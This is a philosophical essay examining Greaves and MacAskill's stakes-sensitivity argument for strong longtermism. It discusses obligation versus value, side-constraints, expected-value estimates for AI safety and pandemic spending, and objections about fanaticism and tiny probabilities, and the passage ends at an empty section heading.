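# Do large differences in expected value create strong moral obligations? The stakes-sensitivity argument and decisions about advanced AI

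## What is best, what one ought to do and what one is obliged to do

The stakes-sensitivity argument is an attempt to derive what a person ought to do from how good the options are. According to the argument, one ought to choose an option close to the best available when the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is modest. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) used it in *The case for strong longtermism* to argue that people today ought to do far more for the distant future than they do. If the argument works, it may also bear on how carefully companies and governments have to proceed with advanced AI.

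Many moral theories deny that we are always obliged to choose the best option. If we were, the stakes-sensitivity argument would be unnecessary. A choice between two charities illustrates the disagreement.

### Two ways to give away $10,000

In the first version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, from September 2019, Greaves and MacAskill imagined a philanthropist called Shivani who has $10,000 and wants to spend it in whatever way would most improve the world. She could buy insecticide-treated bednets for malarial regions, which save a life for about $4,000 on average, or she could pay for pandemic prevention. According to the estimate in Thornley's *Summary* of the 2021 paper, spending $250 billion on stronger healthcare systems would cut the risk of human extinction over the next hundred years by about 1 in 2.2 million, and extinction would prevent at least 10²⁴ future lives in expectation.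 Shivani's $10,000 is one 25-millionth of that spending. If the effect shrinks in proportion, her gift has about a 1 in 55 trillion chance of averting extinction.

Bednets: $10,000 ÷ $4,000 per life = 2.5 lives.

Pandemic prevention: 10²⁴ lives ÷ 55 trillion ≈ 18 billion lives.

These are expected values. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. It is an average, so it need not resemble any likely result. For example, Shivani's pandemic money will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, and most bednets save nobody.

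Shivani wants to do the most good, so on these numbers buying bednets would defeat her own purpose. Greaves and MacAskill note that the step from "better" to "ought" is nearly trivial in her case. Another donor, Ruth, also has $10,000 set aside for charity, but she isn't trying to do the most good with it. Her sister died of malaria, and she wants to buy bednets. Would it be wrong for her to buy them?

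The tiny probability, 1 in 55 trillion, may be a fair reason to doubt that the pandemic gift is better, but it doesn't settle what Ruth would have to do if it were. Greaves and MacAskill themselves list the worry that expected value is too "fanatical" about tiny probabilities among the weakest points in their case. Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of rational choice, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts four major challenges to it.

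Suppose instead that Ruth's money would save two people for certain if she bought nets, or have a one in ten chance of saving 10,000 people alive today if she paid for work on an epidemic. The expected number of lives saved is 2 for the nets and 1,000 for the epidemic work. Few people would deny that the epidemic work is the better prospect, but many would hesitate to say that Ruth acts wrongly if she buys the nets.

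### What she could know at the time

Suppose Ruth funds the epidemic work and it fails, as it will nine times in ten. Although the nets would have been better given what happened, the epidemic work was still better given the information she had when she chose. Philosophers call this second kind of evaluation *ex ante*. Greaves and MacAskill use it throughout. When they call an option "near-best" or discuss its "benefits", they mean its prospects when the choice is made. They usually measure those prospects by expected value, though the official statement of their view allows other measures.

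"Ought" has a matching *subjective* sense, which is the one that can guide action because it depends on evidence and not on facts that nobody could have had. More exactly, it is relative to "the credences that the decision-maker ought to have", where a credence is a degree of confidence. These may differ from the credences the decision-maker actually has. If Ruth has talked herself into believing that epidemics are a thing of the past, that belief does not excuse her, because the evidence does not support it.

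A minority of philosophers, including G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson, hold that "ought" has only an objective sense, fixed by how things really are. Greaves and MacAskill set that view aside, but concede in the 2019 paper that if it is right, the kind of question they want to ask is incoherent.

### Better, ought, obliged

"You should give to the epidemic fund" can mean that the epidemic fund is the better option. This is an *axiological* claim, meaning a claim about how good or bad things are. It ranks prospects but does not by itself imply that anyone ought to do anything.

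It can also mean that Ruth ought to choose the fund, all things considered. Or it can mean that she is obliged to, so that buying nets would be wrong and other people could fairly hold it against her. Both claims are *deontic*, meaning that they concern what one ought to do, may do or must not do, and they are easy to confuse. When someone has a free Saturday and their neighbour is moving house, "You ought to help" may be good advice, even though the neighbour has no claim on that Saturday and no grounds for complaint if the help never comes.

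*In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the "ought" of duty from the "ought" of ideal practical reason, which tracks what is most worth choosing and guides people who want to do better than the minimum. The ideal "ought" differs from "better" because it can take account of rights and promises as well as results. The post argues that the principle behind the stakes-sensitivity argument is beyond dispute if it uses this ideal "ought", because someone who wants to choose well will pick the vastly better option when no serious constraint rules it out and they would lose little by choosing it.

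That may be true, but then the conclusion is weaker than it looks. Ruth could buy the nets and do nothing wrong, even while agreeing that an ideally conscientious person would choose the epidemic fund.

Greaves and MacAskill seem to want more than that. Their argument addresses permissions to favour one's own life and projects, which matter only where there would otherwise be a duty. In a shorter piece, *The moral case for long-term thinking*, MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) conclude that efforts to improve humanity's long-term prospects are more than very effective ways to do good: "we are morally required to take up these efforts." Much of the dispute with their critics is over whether a great deal of expected value can produce a requirement, rather than just a very good reason.

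### Two ways for the best option not to be required

A surgeon could save five patients by taking the organs of one healthy, unwilling person. If only the number of lives counts, this is better by four, but most people think the surgeon must not do it. *Treating persons as means* (Kerstein, 2019) uses a similar case to illustrate the Kantian prohibition on using people merely as means, which holds even when breaking it would promote the overall good. Such a limit is called a *side-constraint*, a term that Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* takes from Robert Nozick. Kant thought the prohibition absolute. Many later deontologists (philosophers who think the rightness of an act does not depend on its results alone) allow that a constraint may be broken if enough lives are at stake, though five would not normally be enough.

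The other kind of case involves no victim. Suppose a passer-by who enters a burning house is certain to save the two strangers trapped inside but has a 60 percent chance of dying. Going in has an expected net gain of 1.4 lives (2 − 0.6). It would be heroic, but hardly anyone would call it wrong to stay outside. Philosophers, following Samuel Scheffler, explain this by a *personal prerogative*, a permission to give one's own life and interests more weight than they have from an impartial point of view.

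A side-constraint makes the better option wrong, so the surgeon neither ought to take the organs nor is obliged to. A prerogative leaves the better option permissible, and even admirable, but not obligatory, so the passer-by may stay outside. Consequentialism, the theory that one ought always to do whatever has the best consequences, allows neither side-constraints nor prerogatives, and so implies that the passer-by who stays outside does wrong. Critics quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* complain that the theory leaves no realm of moral permissions at all.

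Neither idea obviously frees Ruth from an obligation to fund epidemic work. Funding it would violate nobody's rights. Giving up the nets would be a sacrifice, because they matter to her because of her sister, but she would not lose her life or even spend another dollar. Greaves and MacAskill think their argument is clearest in choices like hers, where the total given to charity is fixed and the only decision is where it goes.

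She might have a different defence if she had already promised the money to the bednet charity. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, point out that common-sense morality recognises special obligations as well as constraints and permissions, and the standard example of a special obligation is a promise. Without a promise, she has to say either that her attachment to malaria work frees her from the duty to do the most good, or that she never had that duty.

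### Two theses about the far future

Greaves and MacAskill need the distinction between value and duty because they defend two versions of *strong longtermism*, roughly the view that effects on the far future matter most. They define the far future as everything after some surprisingly distant date, say a hundred years from now.

Axiological strong longtermism is a claim about value, and it covers only "the most important decision situations facing agents today". These are situations in which a society or a person decides how to spend money with no restriction on the cause, or a person chooses a career. According to this claim, in those situations "every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future" and "delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future".

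"Near-best" here means delivering almost all of the available benefit, where benefit is the improvement over a baseline such as wasting the money. The paper's appendix gives an example. Suppose that the best far-future benefit one can get without doing net harm in the near future is ten times the best near-future benefit. Count an option as near-best if it delivers at least 90 percent of the greatest overall benefit available. A near-best option must then deliver at least nine times the best near-future benefit. Its own near-future benefit can be at most one times that amount, so its far-future benefit must be at least eight times that amount.

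Near-future benefits can still be large. Saving two and a half lives from malaria for $10,000 does a great deal of good, and the thesis is only that some other option does many times more.

Deontic strong longtermism is the claim that, in the same situations, "one ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future", and one ought to choose an option that does much more good in the far future than in the near future. "Ought" is used here in its subjective sense.

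For a consequentialist, the deontic thesis follows easily from the axiological one. One ought to choose whatever is best overall. Whatever is best overall is also near-best overall, so by the axiological thesis it is near-best for the far future and does most of its good there. A non-consequentialist rejects the first step, and without it the axiological thesis has no consequences for what anyone ought to do. Mogensen calls this a "logical gap", and Greaves and MacAskill agree that it exists. In 2019 they described how it could arise. A permissible personal point of view could place much more value on some near-term option, so that there would be no obligation to choose the longtermist one. Ruth fits this description. Their stakes-sensitivity argument is meant to close the gap with a more modest principle than consequentialism.

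### From utilitarians to everyone else

Earlier writers had little need to argue from what is best to what one is obliged to do. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) addressed utilitarians, who hold that one is required to do whatever is best for overall welfare. Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of an *existential catastrophe* (human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of the future's value) by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than ten million years, and concluded that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed. He thought some mixed views, which add non-utilitarian elements, would lead to a similar conclusion, but whether a given view does so depends on what it adds.

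Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argued from broader assumptions that what matters most is the trajectory of civilisation over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. But he used "matters" to refer only to good and bad consequences, and explicitly set aside the question of how much the present generation has to sacrifice.

The 2019 working paper addressed that question with a principle that said, roughly, that when the stakes are very high one ought to do "simply whichever option is best", because constraints and prerogatives tend to be outweighed. Mogensen was replying to that version. By 2021 Greaves and MacAskill had narrowed the principle so that it required only a near-best option, and applied only where there are no serious side-constraints and the prerogatives are comparatively minor. The later version does not apply to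 the surgeon's case, so that case is not a counterexample to it.

The paper reappeared as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (Oxford University Press, 2025). The volume also includes three chapters critical of the deontic thesis, by Emma Curran, Charlotte Unruh and Stefan Riedener.

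## The stakes-sensitivity argument, premise by premise

Greaves and MacAskill give the argument two premises and a conclusion. Slightly reworded, it runs as follows.

- First premise: if the axiological stakes are very high, no serious side-constraints apply and the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose a near-best option.
- Second premise: the most important decisions facing agents today meet all three of those conditions.
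- Conclusion: in those decisions, one ought to choose a near-best option.

The argument is valid because the first premise covers every decision of a certain kind and, according to the second, today's most important decisions are of that kind. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise.

This holds only if "very high" has the same meaning in both premises. Mogensen noticed a risk of equivocation in the 2019 version. If "high stakes" means stakes high enough to make constraints and prerogatives insignificant, the principle is true by definition, but it leaves open whether any given choice falls under it. If the phrase means that a lot of value is at stake, which is the reading the argument needs, the principle is a substantive moral claim and may be false.

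The first premise does not mention the future, so it also applies to Ruth's choice between nets and epidemic work, where everyone she could save is alive today. Someone could accept the premise and still reject longtermism, perhaps because they doubt that anyone can predictably affect events a century from now.

### From near-best to the far future

According to axiological strong longtermism, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future. So if a donor picks an option that is not near-best for the far future, that option is not near-best overall either, and by the conclusion of the stakes-sensitivity argument the donor has not done what they ought to do. One therefore ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future, which is the first half of deontic strong longtermism. The second half, about options that do much more good in the far future than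 in the near future, follows in the same way.

The word "every" is essential because, if only some near-best options were near-best for the far future, the donor could satisfy the conclusion by choosing one that was not.

Deontic strong longtermism gives one condition that a choice has to meet, but there may be others. An option that is near-best for the far future might still be wrong to choose, for example because it would cause immense suffering now. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, points out that even this version of longtermism requires us to do what is best for the long term only in decisions that meet the three conditions. If Ruth owed her $10,000 to someone else, and the debt counted as a serious constraint, the argument would not show that she must give the money away.

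### What the first premise leaves alone

Because of these conditions, the first premise is compatible with some absolute rules, such as a rule that a parent may always save their own child, whatever else is at stake, or a rule that nobody may ever torture another person. Greaves and MacAskill allow for both. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls the principle "extremely modest" for this reason. Moderate deontologists already accept the stronger claim that even the most serious side-constraint gives way when enough is at stake.

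In Thornley's paraphrase, the condition about side-constraints requires only that the much better actions not violate a serious constraint. Whether other available actions are atrocious makes no difference.

In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill consider whether the guillotine would be justified if the French Revolution led, in the long run, to a more liberal and democratic world. They think not, because absolute or nearly absolute prohibitions are much more plausible when the constraint is so serious, and because there is almost always another way to get a similar long-term benefit. France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. The claim about alternatives is an empirical generalisation that could fail in a particular case, but the first premise doesn't depend on it. If an atrocity were the only route to a near-best result, it would still violate a serious side-constraint,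 so the premise would not apply.

### How near is near-best?

The first premise is modest about when it applies, but much less modest about what one then has to do.

Suppose Ruth could also fund a vaccine project that would save 1,200 people in expectation, compared with 1,000 for the epidemic work and two for the nets. Under the 90 percent threshold in the paper's appendix, a near-best option must save at least 1,080 people in expectation. The epidemic work falls short of that, so if the conditions of the first premise hold, Ruth ought not to fund it, even though it does 500 times as much expected good as the nets.

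The 90 percent figure is only an illustration, and Greaves and MacAskill leave the exact threshold open. At 80 percent, the epidemic work would pass. But any threshold is a share of the maximum, so doing an enormous amount of good is never enough by itself. If there were a fourth project that would save 5,000 people, the epidemic work and the vaccine project would both fall short.

The proof in the same appendix shows why the case against ordinary near-term charity may not need such a high threshold. Let N be the greatest near-future benefit available, and suppose the best far-future benefit available without net harm in the near future is at least n times N. Let t be the share of the maximum that an option must deliver to count as near-best.

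Overall benefit of a near-best option: at least t × n × N.

Part of it that can come from the near future: at most N.

Far-future benefit: at least (t × n − 1) × N.

The appendix's example, with n = 10 and t = 0.9, gives eight times N. With n = 1,000, even t = 0.1 gives a far-future benefit of at least 99 times N. So if far-future options are superior by anything like the margin that Greaves and MacAskill estimate, a premise that required only a tenth of the maximum would still imply that donors should put the far future first, but not that they should do nearly as much for it as they can.

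Other statements of the principle omit "near-best". MacAskill and colleagues hold that we must perform the action with the best effects when its effects are much better than those of any other available action and any difference in personal sacrifice is comparatively small. In Thornley's paraphrase, when some actions have much better effects than all the others, we should perform one of those actions. These similar statements have different implications for Ruth's three-way choice.

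| Version | What Ruth ought to do |
|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, 2019 | Fund the vaccine project, because it is best |
| MacAskill and colleagues | No answer, because the best option is only a fifth better than the next |
| Greaves and MacAskill, 2021, with a 90 percent threshold | Fund the vaccine project |
| Thornley | Fund either the vaccine project or the epidemic work |

The missing answer leads to an awkward result. If Ruth could choose only between the nets and the epidemic work, she would have to fund the epidemic work. But if a project slightly better than the epidemic work became available, the principle would no longer apply, and she could buy the nets. Both "near-best" and Thornley's wording avoid this result.

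### Lies, war and public office

Greaves and MacAskill support the first premise with examples in which moral rules seem to become less strict as the stakes rise. Kant held that one should not lie even if a friend's life depends on it. A common objection is that his view ignores the stakes.

The example is good evidence against treating every constraint as absolute, but weaker evidence for the first premise. Someone who rejects Kant's verdict is only committed to saying that one may lie. Most people would add that one ought to lie, but a duty to save a friend's life when doing so requires only a few false words would explain that just as well as the premise does. Lying is both the better of the two options and the one that prevents a death, so we cannot tell from this case which of these facts creates the duty.

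War is a better example because it involves real requirements. In the 2019 paper, Greaves and MacAskill think that people living in Britain during the Second World War were required to live far more frugally, separate from their families and take significant risks with their own lives, because so much was at stake. If high stakes can override the prerogative to refuse sacrifices this large, they can presumably override the prerogative to refuse minor ones.

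But wartime duty did not require people to make a near-best contribution. A Londoner who volunteered as an air-raid warden did what she ought to have done, even if she would have been somewhat more useful in a factory. Fairness may explain much of her duty, since others were making sacrifices that benefited her. If she alone could have broken an enemy cipher and shortened the war by a year, her staying a warden would be harder to defend. That suggests a duty not to pass up a vastly better option, which is weaker than a duty to come close to the best.

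Greaves and MacAskill also cite Thomas Nagel's observation that public morality tends to be more consequentialist than private morality. They suggest that this is partly because governments usually make decisions with higher stakes, though they acknowledge that Nagel emphasised a different explanation. A town councillor spending a small budget on park benches may not put them outside her friends' houses, though very little is at stake, whereas a private citizen who buys a bench may put it wherever her friends would like it. The difference seems to come from the councillor's office and whose money is being spent. Stakes may matter as well, but Nagel's observation is weak evidence that they do.

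### The likeness to Singer

Greaves and MacAskill describe their first premise as very similar to a principle from Peter Singer's work on famine relief. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer 1972) gives a stronger and a weaker version of the principle. According to the stronger version, we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance". The weaker version, which Greaves and MacAskill quote, applies when we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing "anything morally significant".

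The weaker version does not settle Ruth's original choice, because funding the epidemic work means giving up the chance to save two people from malaria, and two lives are morally significant. The stronger version does settle it, because two lives are not comparable in importance to 1,000. But it would not require her to choose the vaccine project over the epidemic work, since saving 1,000 people is comparable in importance to saving 1,200. Singer's principle also covers only the prevention of bad things, while the first premise covers benefits of any kind.

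MacAskill and colleagues adapt Singer's best-known example. A child asks you to wade into a shallow pond to fetch her football. Wading in would have the best effects, because her joy would outweigh your frustration at ruining your clothes, but you are not obliged to do it. If she were drowning, you would have to wade in. They conclude that you must do what is best in the second case because the stakes are high and the sacrifice is small.

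That may be right, but the two cases differ in more than the size of the stakes, because a drowning child needs to be rescued and a child without her football doesn't. A duty to rescue people from death when this takes little sacrifice could explain both verdicts, without any principle about how much better one option is than another.

*In defense of stakes sensitivity* gives a case that comes closer to what Greaves and MacAskill need. You have two buttons, and only the first one you press will work. One sends a robot lifeguard to a drowning person, and the other supports the arts. Some people may think you are allowed to support the arts. But if the life-saving button would avert a genocide, pressing the arts button would be "clearly indecent". The effort required of you is the same in both cases, and both buttons do some good, so the permission disappears because far more is at stake.

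Suppose one button saves 1,000 strangers and another saves 1,200. If there is no reason to prefer the first button, pressing it seems wrong, because 200 more people die for no reason. This is probably the best argument for a threshold close to the maximum, and so for a duty to choose a near-best option. But the first premise also applies when there is a comparatively minor reason to prefer the lesser option. If Ruth's sister had worked for the epidemic fund, many people who would blame Ruth for buying nets would hesitate to blame her for choosing that fund over the vaccine project.

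The examples therefore support a principle close to Thornley's paraphrase: when some options are vastly better than the rest and require little sacrifice, we ought to choose one of them. This principle rules out the nets but does not require a near-best option, and Greaves and MacAskill give no separate argument for that requirement.

### What changed after 2019

The 2019 version made stronger claims. Its first premise was that the options best for the very long run are enormously better overall than even the options best for the short run. Its second premise, which Mogensen named the Stakes Principle, was that we must choose the best option when the stakes are very high, because constraints and prerogatives then "tend to be outweighed".

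The conclusion did not strictly follow from a premise that said "tend to", because a tendency can have exceptions and decisions about the far future might be among them. The 2021 premise fixes this by building the exceptions into its conditions.

This also answers several objections. People who think that some constraints or prerogatives are absolute can accept the 2021 premise. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill had to reply to them that few people accept absolutism, and that longtermism seldom requires anyone to give up their life or their child, or to live on $2 a day. In 2021 they made the second reply part of the argument. Replacing "best" with "near-best" removed another problem, since it is hard to believe that a donor does wrong by choosing an option one percent worse than the best.

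The narrowing makes the second premise harder to defend. Greaves and MacAskill now have to show both that far-future options are enormously better and that the decisions they care about involve no serious side-constraints and only minor prerogatives.

Mogensen's main objections still apply after the change. In one, Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in the transmitter room of a television station, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for a huge audience. Many people think we ought to save him however many viewers there are. Leaving the match on requires no personal sacrifice and apparently no serious violation of anyone's rights. So if the viewers' total enjoyment outweighs Jones's suffering, the 2021 premise seems to imply that we ought to leave him there. Mogensen's other objection, about choices that determine which people will exist, also concerns the value at stake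 rather than the sacrifices or rights violations involved in promoting it.

Mogensen compares the thinking behind the Stakes Principle to a pair of scales, which can always be tipped by adding enough weight to one side. The 2021 version removes most of the weight from the other side, but it does not answer someone who doubts that more total value always creates a stronger duty. Charlotte Unruh raises this kind of doubt about the 2021 wording. She argues that the duty of beneficence is limited from the start, so people don't need a prerogative to escape a general duty to do the most good.

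The premise does not seem to have changed again since 2021. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a reply to Unruh's chapter in the 2025 collection that Greaves and colleagues edited, quotes the 2021 wording exactly.

### If nothing is simply good

Judith Jarvis Thomson rejected the idea of "the good". On a view like hers, a holiday can be good for someone and a knife can be good for cutting, but no state of the world is simply better than another. There are then no axiological stakes, so the first premise never applies.

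Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument as stated has no force for people who believe this. But they say such people still have to explain why minor constraints and prerogatives are overridden when the stakes are very high, as in wartime. They expect any such explanation to lead to similar conclusions by a similar route.

This is convincing for Ruth's choice. Someone who rejects "the good" can still say that Ruth ought to help prevent an epidemic because it would be terrible for each person it killed. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* makes a related point in reply to the philosopher David Wiggins, who objected to treating beneficence as a matter of increasing the net quantity of good in the world. The paper argues that someone who cares about each individual separately and gives everyone's interests their due weight can choose the same option as someone who set out to maximise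 value.

The reply is less convincing for the far future. Preventing extinction would allow vast numbers of people to exist, but if humanity dies out, those people will never exist, so extinction won't have been bad for them. A follower of Thomson could therefore accept demanding duties in wartime and in Ruth's case without accepting a similar duty to bring about a large and flourishing future.

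## When a difference in expected value counts as very high stakes

The first premise applies only when the axiological stakes are "very high", and Greaves and MacAskill do not define the phrase. As Mogensen pointed out about the 2019 version, it can mean enough value to outweigh everything on the other side, or just a lot of value. On the first reading, the premise cannot help Ruth decide what to do with her $10,000, because she cannot tell whether it applies until she knows whether the epidemic work outweighs her reasons for buying nets.

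On the second reading, Ruth can check whether the premise applies by estimating benefits, but cases like that of Jones in the transmitter room may refute the premise. Greaves and MacAskill need this reading because their main evidence for high stakes comes from estimates of how much good different ways of spending money would do.

### Differences and ratios

In Ruth's original choice, the epidemic work saves 998 more people in expectation than the nets do, which is 500 times as many. Either the difference or the ratio can be large while the other is small. A busker who can cheer up either one passer-by or 500 faces the same ratio as Ruth, but nobody would call the stakes very high. If a health minister must choose between a programme that saves 1,000,000 people and one that saves 1,000,998, the ratio is barely above one, but the difference is still 998 lives, and that is a lot to have at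 stake.

So the difference seems closer to what matters. But a huge difference may not be enough if it is the sum of many trivial ones. Suppose it is permissible for a host to serve her guests the second-best wine in her cellar, though the best would please them slightly more. Then she may presumably do so at every dinner, and over enough dinners the lost pleasure adds up to any total. Mogensen argues similarly, using the case of a woman deciding when to conceive, that if a slightly worse choice is permissible, so is resolving to keep making it, even though the difference in value then grows without limit.

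Another drawback of ratios is that they depend on the baseline from which benefits are counted. Greaves and MacAskill use a baseline in which the money is wasted. If Ruth instead counted from what she would otherwise have done, which is to buy nets, the benefit of the nets would be zero and the ratio would be undefined, but the difference would still be 998 lives. Greaves and MacAskill think that other plausible baselines would have little effect on their argument, and they are probably right, given how large their margins are.

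### What $100 could achieve

Greaves and MacAskill's largest estimate is for spending on AI safety and policy. In surveys, experts tended to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at between 1 and 10 percent. To be conservative, Greaves and MacAskill assumed a probability of 0.1 percent over the coming century. They also assumed that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1 percent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen.

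Risk removed by $1 billion: 0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.

Risk removed by $100, a ten-millionth of that sum: 1 in a trillion.

The value of removing this risk depends on how many people would otherwise live in the future, and they used three estimates of that number. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ expected lives. They consider this conservative, since even a 0.01 percent credence that humanity fills the Milky Way would contribute 10³² by itself. Their low estimate is 10¹⁸. Their restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, is for a humanity that never leaves Earth and lasts a million years, with ten billion lives per century. They made similar calculations for pandemics and asteroids.

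| Lives saved, or equivalent benefit, per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-future benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the last column, AI spending is the only option that beats bednets, by a factor of 4,000. Pandemic preparedness falls slightly short of bednets, and asteroid detection does so by a factor of about 800. Asteroid detection is the easiest to quantify, while Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence for AI safety. So if the future is only as large as the restricted estimate, their case depends entirely on the AI figure, which has the least evidence behind it.

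They also tried much more pessimistic inputs for AI: 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001 percent chance of catastrophe, and $1 billion preventing only 0.001 percent of such catastrophes.

Risk removed by $1 billion: 0.001% × 0.001% = 1 in 10 billion.

Lives per $100: 10¹⁴ ÷ (10 billion × 10 million) = 0.001.

Bednets are then 25 times better. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be unreasonable to hold all three of these views together, but acknowledge that this is contentious. All these figures are illustrations from 2021, when the one major foundation with a focus on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it. They are not estimates of what another billion dollars would achieve today.

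If these differences in expected value are moral stakes, the results at the other end of the table are strange too. On the main estimate, giving one cent to AI safety does as much expected good as saving 100 million lives, which is more people than died in the Second World War. Greaves and MacAskill's best examples of high stakes are emergencies, such as wartime, in which people temporarily lose some of their ordinary freedom to please themselves. If a cent is enough to create an emergency, that loss would be permanent. The first premise overrides only comparatively minor prerogatives, so we would keep the more important ones, but the comparison with wartime becomes much less persuasive.

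### The benefit ratio

Greaves and MacAskill rest their case on a more general condition, called the *benefit ratio*, rather than on any one row of the table. It holds when the greatest far-future benefit available without net harm in the near future is many times the greatest near-future benefit available. If "many times" means at least *n* times, the AI estimate satisfies the condition with *n* = 4,000 even in the last column, provided that no option does much more near-future good than bednets. They say they cannot prove this, but even large upward adjustments to the near-future benefit would leave that margin mostly intact.

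The paper's appendix derives both halves of axiological strong longtermism from this condition. The earlier example, in which *n* = 10, covered the half about the size of far-future benefits. The other half, that near-best options overall are near-best for the far future, follows from the same arithmetic. In that example, every option that delivers at least 90 percent of the available overall benefit also delivers at least 80 percent of the available far-future benefit. This holds only if we first remove any options that do net harm in the near future. Suppose the best harmless option delivers 100 units of far-future benefit, and another option delivers 1,000 units but does 950 units of harm now. The harmful option's overall benefit is only 50, so the harmless one is better overall, even though it delivers just a tenth of the greatest far-future benefit. Greaves and MacAskill consider the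 restriction innocuous for their purposes.

The benefit ratio cannot show by itself that the stakes are very high, because it stays the same whether someone gives a dollar or a billion dollars. The busker's choice could satisfy a similar condition. Getting from the condition to the second premise also requires a large difference in value, and for the far future that difference is nearly always a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous number.

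### A thousand lives for certain

Greaves and MacAskill give an example in which multiplying probability by value seems to mislead us. One option saves a thousand lives for sure. The other has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion lives and otherwise saves nobody.

Safe option: 1,000 lives.

Risky option: 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹² = 1,000,000 lives.

The risky option is a thousand times better in expectation, but anyone who takes it can be practically certain that a thousand people will die for nothing. Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if it implies that a big enough prize always justifies giving up a sure benefit, however unlikely the prize is. Greaves and MacAskill reply with an argument from a 2020 paper by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. In a sequence of gambles, the first saves a thousand people for certain, and the second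 has a 99 percent chance of saving two thousand. Each later gamble multiplies the chance of winning by 0.99 and doubles the number of people saved. Each seems better than the one before, since doubling the prize more than makes up for a slightly smaller chance of winning it. After 2,750 steps, the chance of winning is below one in a trillion. If every gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than saving a thousand people for certain.

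Someone who wants to keep transitivity and reject that conclusion has to object to one of the steps. Doubling the prize is only an example, so it isn't enough to say that the prize should have grown faster. They have to hold that, at some step, a slight fall in the probability of winning outweighs any increase in the prize. Beckstead and Thomas call this "timidity" and show that it leads to extreme risk aversion in some cases. It can also make the ranking of two options depend on facts about distant parts of the universe that neither option could affect.

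This is a powerful argument about which gamble is better, but a weaker one about duty, which is the subject of the original example. Greaves and MacAskill report the intuition that saving the thousand is "at least permissible". They treat this as a possible objection to expected value, but one could also accept that the risky option is better and conclude that the first premise is false.

The sequence can't rule this out unless "ought to choose this rather than that" is also transitive, and Mogensen gives a case, from Frances Kamm and Johann Frick, where it seems not to be. You ought to turn a train away from five people, even though it will kill one person on another track. You ought to let a train kill five people rather than stop it by pushing someone in front of it, which he would survive with injuries that make his life barely worth living. But suppose the only choice is between turning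 the train so that it kills a certain man and pushing that same man so that he survives with those injuries. Then it is not true that you ought to turn the train, because pushing him is better for him and worse for nobody. So even if we ought to choose each gamble in the sequence over the one before it, it might still be permissible to choose the first over the last.

### Governments and single donors

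The probabilities in the argument for longtermism may not be so small that acting on them would be fanatical. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. On the 2021 figures, the chance that $1 billion of AI safety spending averts a catastrophe is ten times higher, so a government that ignored it would be taking a risk to everyone less seriously than careful cyclists take the risk to themselves.

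A single donor has much less influence. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $10 billion would reduce extinction risk by one in 100,000 and that a philanthropist's gift of $10,000 would have a proportional effect. They calculate that the gift would reduce the risk by one in ten billion, but $10,000 is a millionth of $10 billion, so the reduction should be one in 100 billion. Their figure would be right if the larger sum were $1 billion, as in their AI estimate. Either way, it is hard to find ordinary decisions that depend on such small chances. Wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive might reduce the risk of death by one in a billion, and Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this is why people wear them on short journeys.

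Greaves and MacAskill conclude that the probabilities may be problematically small for individuals but not for society. However, 100,000 donors giving $10,000 each would provide the whole $1 billion. If each of them may ignore the chance that their own gift makes the difference, nobody has to give, and together they pass up a chance that a government ought to take. Greaves and MacAskill are inclined to trust our intuitions about the societal case over our intuitions about tiny probabilities, partly because psychologists have found that people handle such probabilities badly. Another possible answer is that the duty belongs to the group, and Ruth's share depends on what the group asks of its members. Governments would then have a much stronger obligation than she does.

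One could also set a threshold and ignore every probability below it. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, lists some proposed thresholds: around 1 in 100,000 (Condorcet), 1 in a million (Borel) and about 1 in 2 quadrillion (the philosopher Bradley Monton). The billion-dollar programme counts under both Borel's and Monton's thresholds, but the $10,000 gift counts only under Monton's.

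But a gift does the good shown in the first two columns of the table only if it averts a catastrophe and the future then turns out to be vast. Greaves and MacAskill note that one could reach the low estimate of 10¹⁸ lives with a one-in-a-billion credence in a future where humanity settles the solar system and 10²⁷ people live. The chance that $1 billion averts a catastrophe and that this future follows is then 1 in 100 trillion, far below Borel's threshold. For a gift of $10,000, the chance is 1 in 10 quintillion, below even Monton's. The comparison with helmets and seat belts is therefore fair for the restricted estimate, which needs no such credence, but not for the larger ones.

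### Weighing the worst outcomes more heavily

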